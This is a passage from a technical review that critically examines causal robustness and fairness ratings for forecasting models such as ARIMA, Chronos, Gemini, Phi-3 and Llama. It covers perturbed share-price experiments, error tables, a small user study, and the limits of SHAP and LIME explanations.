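The analyst compares the model's scores on both metrics with those of two artificial models. One predicts at random, and the other bases its predictions entirely on the protected attribute, for example by approving every loan for one group and rejecting every loan for another. A score near the second model's suggests bias. The H-XAI paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledges that these baselines may not resemble real misuse.

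### Disturbing share-price histories

Causal ratings were first developed to measure bias in sentiment analysis software. *Rating Multi-Modal Time-Series Forecasting Models (MM-TSFM) for Robustness Through a Causal Lens* (Lakkaraju, Kaur et al., 2024) applied them to forecasting models that can accept charts as well as numbers. A larger study in February 2025 tested perturbed inputs directly.

In *On Creating a Causally Grounded Usable Rating Method for Assessing the Robustness*, Lakkaraju, Kaur and colleagues (2025) used about a year of daily prices for Meta, Google, Pfizer, Merck, Wells Fargo and Citigroup. Each forecaster received 80 days of prices and predicted the next 20. The researchers altered every 80th price, so each 80-day input contained one altered value. They set it to zero (as in a data-entry error), halved it (as in a stock split), or deleted it.

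The forecasting models included two time series foundation models, Chronos and MOMENT, and the classical model ARIMA, which predicts from past values and past errors. The researchers also tested two general-purpose models that newer ones have since replaced, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Microsoft's Phi-3, each with and without a chart of the prices.

The outcome was the largest error in each 20-day forecast, and the effect score was the average treatment effect (ATE) of the disturbance on that error. The table shows the effect scores, adjusted for company, beside the ordinary scaled errors. A scaled error of 1 is about the average error of a naive one-day forecast.

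| Forecaster | Scaled error, clean | Scaled error, zero | Scaled error, gap | Effect score, zero | Effect score, gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARIMA | 3.79 | 18.36 | 3.79 | 59.80 | 7.42 |
| Chronos | 4.18 | 5.40 | 4.10 | 6.31 | 8.80 |
| Gemini | 4.64 | 6.13 | 4.64 | 10.41 | 7.06 |
| Gemini with chart | 10.37 | 5.65 | 5.39 | 9.49 | 6.48 |
| Phi-3 with chart | 7.19 | 8.87 | 7.11 | 15.57 | 35.35 |
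| Phi-3 | 8.91 | 9.19 | 8.68 | 23.99 | 46.50 |
| MOMENT | 9.03 | 9.32 | 9.03 | 15.33 | 10.87 |
| Random baseline | 86.45 | 86.99 | 86.65 | 15.36 | 16.63 |
| Biased baseline | 947.56 | 947.56 | 947.56 | 0 | 0 |

The clearest result is for ARIMA, the most accurate forecaster on clean data. A single zero in 80 prices raised its scaled error almost fivefold, which a buyer who looked only at accuracy on clean data would miss.

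Many of the other effect scores are doubtful. Deleting a price slightly lowered Phi-3's scaled error, yet Phi-3's effect score for gaps is 46.50. Chronos has a higher score for gaps than for zeros, although gaps did not hurt its accuracy and zeros raised its scaled error by 29%. The largest error can change when the average error doesn't, but that is unlikely to explain such big differences. The random baseline has scores of about 16, although it doesn't use the altered price. Its errors are large and scattered, so its scores are noisier than a good forecaster's, but they should still be close to zero.

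How the researchers calculated the scores probably contributed to this. They deliberately created confounding by making disturbed windows twice as likely to enter the sample for a chosen company or industry. They then removed it by matching disturbed windows with similar undisturbed ones, and reported the largest effect across several such samples. Because each effect is an absolute value, chance differences in either direction count as harm, and taking the largest effect makes this worse. When they matched on industry instead of company, the biased baseline scored about 100, because a window from Meta could then be matched with one from Google.

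Matching is unnecessary when the researchers control the disturbance. They can run each window through the model twice, with and without the altered price, and average the differences in error. Company and industry are then the same in both runs, so there is nothing to adjust for. Matching is useful for faults that occurred on their own, such as sensor failures that were more common in winter.

Another score, PIE%, is meant to show how much confounding distorts the apparent effect. It is the difference between the raw and adjusted effects, multiplied by 100. In the winter example, where the effects are 2.8 and 1, it would be 180. Despite its name, the score isn't a percentage, because the formula doesn't divide by the size of the effect. Gemini with a chart averaged 523 and Phi-3 without one averaged 2,678, which are differences of about 5 and 27 in the units of the share price.

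Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that charts generally made the general-purpose models more robust, and that models trained on time series were more robust than general-purpose ones. Averaged over all disturbances and both kinds of matching, the effect scores fell from 8.34 to 6.49 for Gemini and from 28.53 to 21.94 for Phi-3 when the models received charts. The scores are so noisy that these differences are weak evidence. The conclusion about training depends on Phi-3, since Gemini scored better than Chronos (8.42) and MOMENT (17.46) with or without charts.

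The final ratings discard more information. The software sorts the models by score and divides them into three levels, so a model's rating depends on which other models it is compared with. For scaled error with a missing price, MOMENT got the same bottom rating as the biased baseline, although MOMENT's error was 9.03 and the baseline's was 947.56.

### Do the ratings help people?

Lakkaraju and colleagues also asked 26 people from universities and industry to rank six forecasting models from graphs of their errors, with averages and standard deviations. The participants then saw the method's rankings and rated how easy it was to compare the models each way, from 1 (hardest) to 5 (easiest).

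| Comparison | Ease with graphs | Ease with rankings | p-value | Correlation with participants' own ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness to a zero | 2.70 | 3.23 | 0.030 | 0.91 |
| Robustness to a halved value | 2.65 | 3.07 | 0.059 | 0.14 |
| Fairness across industries | 2.54 | 2.92 | 0.12 | 0.73 |

The researchers counted p-values below 0.1 as significant, a threshold that both robustness comparisons met and the fairness comparison did not. The p-values appear to be one-sided. Two-sided tests would double them, leaving none below the usual 0.05. The result is also unsurprising, because reading a finished ranking takes less work than making one. The study didn't test whether the ratings helped people choose better forecasters, which would be more useful to know.

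### Rating forecasters by where they err

Widener and colleagues combined ratings with explanations on four datasets: share prices for six companies, one building's electricity use, pedestrian counts from 66 sensors in Melbourne, and monthly sales of 2,674 car parts. About 76% of the car-part values are zero. They compared ARIMA, gradient boosting, Chronos, and Meta's language model Llama with and without further training on the data. The gradient boosting model, which combines many decision trees, used lags, moving averages, calendar variables and other features the researchers chose for each dataset.

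Gradient boosting had the lowest scaled error on all four datasets, though on the finance data Chronos had a lower average percentage error, at 5.3% against gradient boosting's 10.3%. The researchers then calculated an ATE with series identity as the treatment, and a WRS across months for share prices and car parts and across weekdays for pedestrians. They left out the electricity data because it contained only one series.

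| Dataset and model | Scaled error | ATE between series | WRS between months or weekdays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance: gradient boosting | 4.32 | 28.76 | 0.85 |
| Finance: Chronos | 5.48 | 13.64 | 0.66 |
| Finance: ARIMA | 7.69 | 18.19 | 0.75 |
| Finance: Llama, trained further | 8.92 | 20.20 | 0.85 |
| Finance: Llama | 88.06 | 106.02 | 0.27 |
| Pedestrians: gradient boosting | 1.00 | 320.50 | 0.87 |
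| Pedestrians: Llama, trained further | 1.77 | 500.30 | 0.39 |
| Pedestrians: ARIMA | 1.86 | 2,803.08 | 0.83 |
| Pedestrians: Llama | 3.21 | 975.48 | 0.49 |
| Car parts: gradient boosting | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Car parts: ARIMA | 1.38 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Car parts: Llama, trained further | – | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Car parts: Llama | – | 0.47 | 0.63 |

Gradient boosting has the highest WRS on every dataset, though in finance it ties with the further-trained Llama. Widener and colleagues conclude that gradient boosting's good average accuracy hides errors that are uneven over time.

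The SHAP plots do not show that the errors vary by month and weekday. For share prices, four of the five most important features in gradient boosting were lags and the other was a five-day moving average, while the day and month hardly mattered. For pedestrian counts, the values from one week and one day earlier dominated, and a weekend flag had little effect. Errors can still vary with the calendar when calendar features barely affect the forecast, because an error also depends on what happened. Someone reading only these plots might therefore wrongly conclude that the calendar is unimportant. A model may even do badly in December because it ignores the month.

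The explanations had problems too. The surrogate for Chronos probably wasn't a close copy on the pedestrian data, where its scaled error was about half that of Chronos (0.71 against 1.47). In finance, the two had about the same scaled error. The researchers also used a version of LIME that replaces stretches of the history and measures the change in the last forecast value. Its results changed when they divided the history into 10 stretches instead of 20. For car parts, replacing stretches with zeros mostly produced importances of zero, because sales were usually zero already.

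### Uneven errors and fragile models

One complaint against SHAP was that it doesn't measure robustness to disturbed inputs. The ratings of Widener and colleagues don't measure it either, because their experiments don't disturb the inputs. The ATE compares errors on one series with errors on another, and the WRS compares errors at different times. Forecasters A and B make almost the same forecasts on clean data, so they would get almost the same scores, even though A is much more vulnerable to a fault at lag 1.

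The causal part adds little here either. All the share-price series cover the same dates, as do all the car-part series, so the month has no influence on which series the model forecasts. Adjusting for the month therefore leaves the averages unchanged, and the ATE is just the difference in average error. It is also hard to say what intervening on the series would mean, since nobody can turn Pfizer's price history into Meta's.

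The ATE is in the units of each dataset, so gradient boosting's 320.50 for pedestrians can't be compared with its 0.22 for car parts. Scale can also differ between series in the same dataset. A forecaster that is always 5% off makes an error of $20 on a $400 share and $2 on a $40 share, so it would look inconsistent even though its percentage error is the same. Dividing each error by the typical size or variation of its series would largely solve this.

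Another weakness of the WRS is that it counts statistically detectable differences regardless of their size. Suppose a model's average error is 10 on Mondays and 12 on Sundays, with a standard deviation of 3 and 50 errors for each day. The t-statistic is 3.3, which is significant at all three confidence levels and gives a score of 2.4. If another model has average errors of 100 and 110, with a standard deviation of 75 and the same number of errors, the t-statistic is 0.67 and the score is 0, although the gap is five times as large. This may be why Llama had the best WRS in finance despite a scaled error of 88. The t-test also treats errors as independent. If neighbouring hourly errors have a correlation of 0.9, a day's 24 errors provide only about as much information about the average error as two independent errors would.

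The monthly scores have a more basic problem. The test data were the last fifth of each series, which is about 50 trading days for shares and 11 months for car parts. No calendar month occurs twice in either, so a bad score for February could mean that the models are bad at forecasting February in general or only that this February was unusual. The models also fed their forecasts back in to cover the whole test period, so later months were further ahead and probably harder to predict. The weekday scores for pedestrians are more credible because each weekday occurs many times.

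Widener and colleagues suggest that the WRS rises when a model relies on features that vary with the month or weekday, but they didn't test this by removing such features and rating the model again. They also acknowledge that they didn't compare the ratings with other fairness methods or try them on synthetic data with known answers. Their rating tables don't include the random and biased baselines, so a reader can't tell whether 0.85 is close to the score of a deliberately biased model.

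### What a rating adds

A rating compares forecasts with what happened, which an ordinary SHAP value or counterfactual does not. It can therefore show, without access to the model's code or training data, that a model is unreliable on Sundays or at one sensor. For this purpose, a chart of average scaled errors by weekday, with their uncertainty, would be easier to interpret than the WRS.

Choosing the faults still takes judgement. If a model was trained on one shop's records, an analyst can check those records to see which conditions are new to it. Jander and colleagues point out that this is much harder for time series foundation models, because their training data are so large and varied that it is unclear what would count as a shift away from them.

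Ratings also average over cases, so opposite effects can cancel. If the treatment is warm weather and the outcome is the power forecast, the ATE is 1 GW for forecaster E but 0 for forecaster D, whose response to warmth reverses between summer and winter. Lakkaraju and colleagues recommend SHAP for finding such variation. In their credit example, halving the requested loan raised a model's average creditworthiness score by only 0.06. An individual applicant can learn very little about their own chances from that average.

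A causal rating could show an operator that the model tends to do badly on Sundays, but it can't explain why tonight's load forecast is unusually high. It doesn't identify the input that raised this forecast, or the change that would have lowered it.
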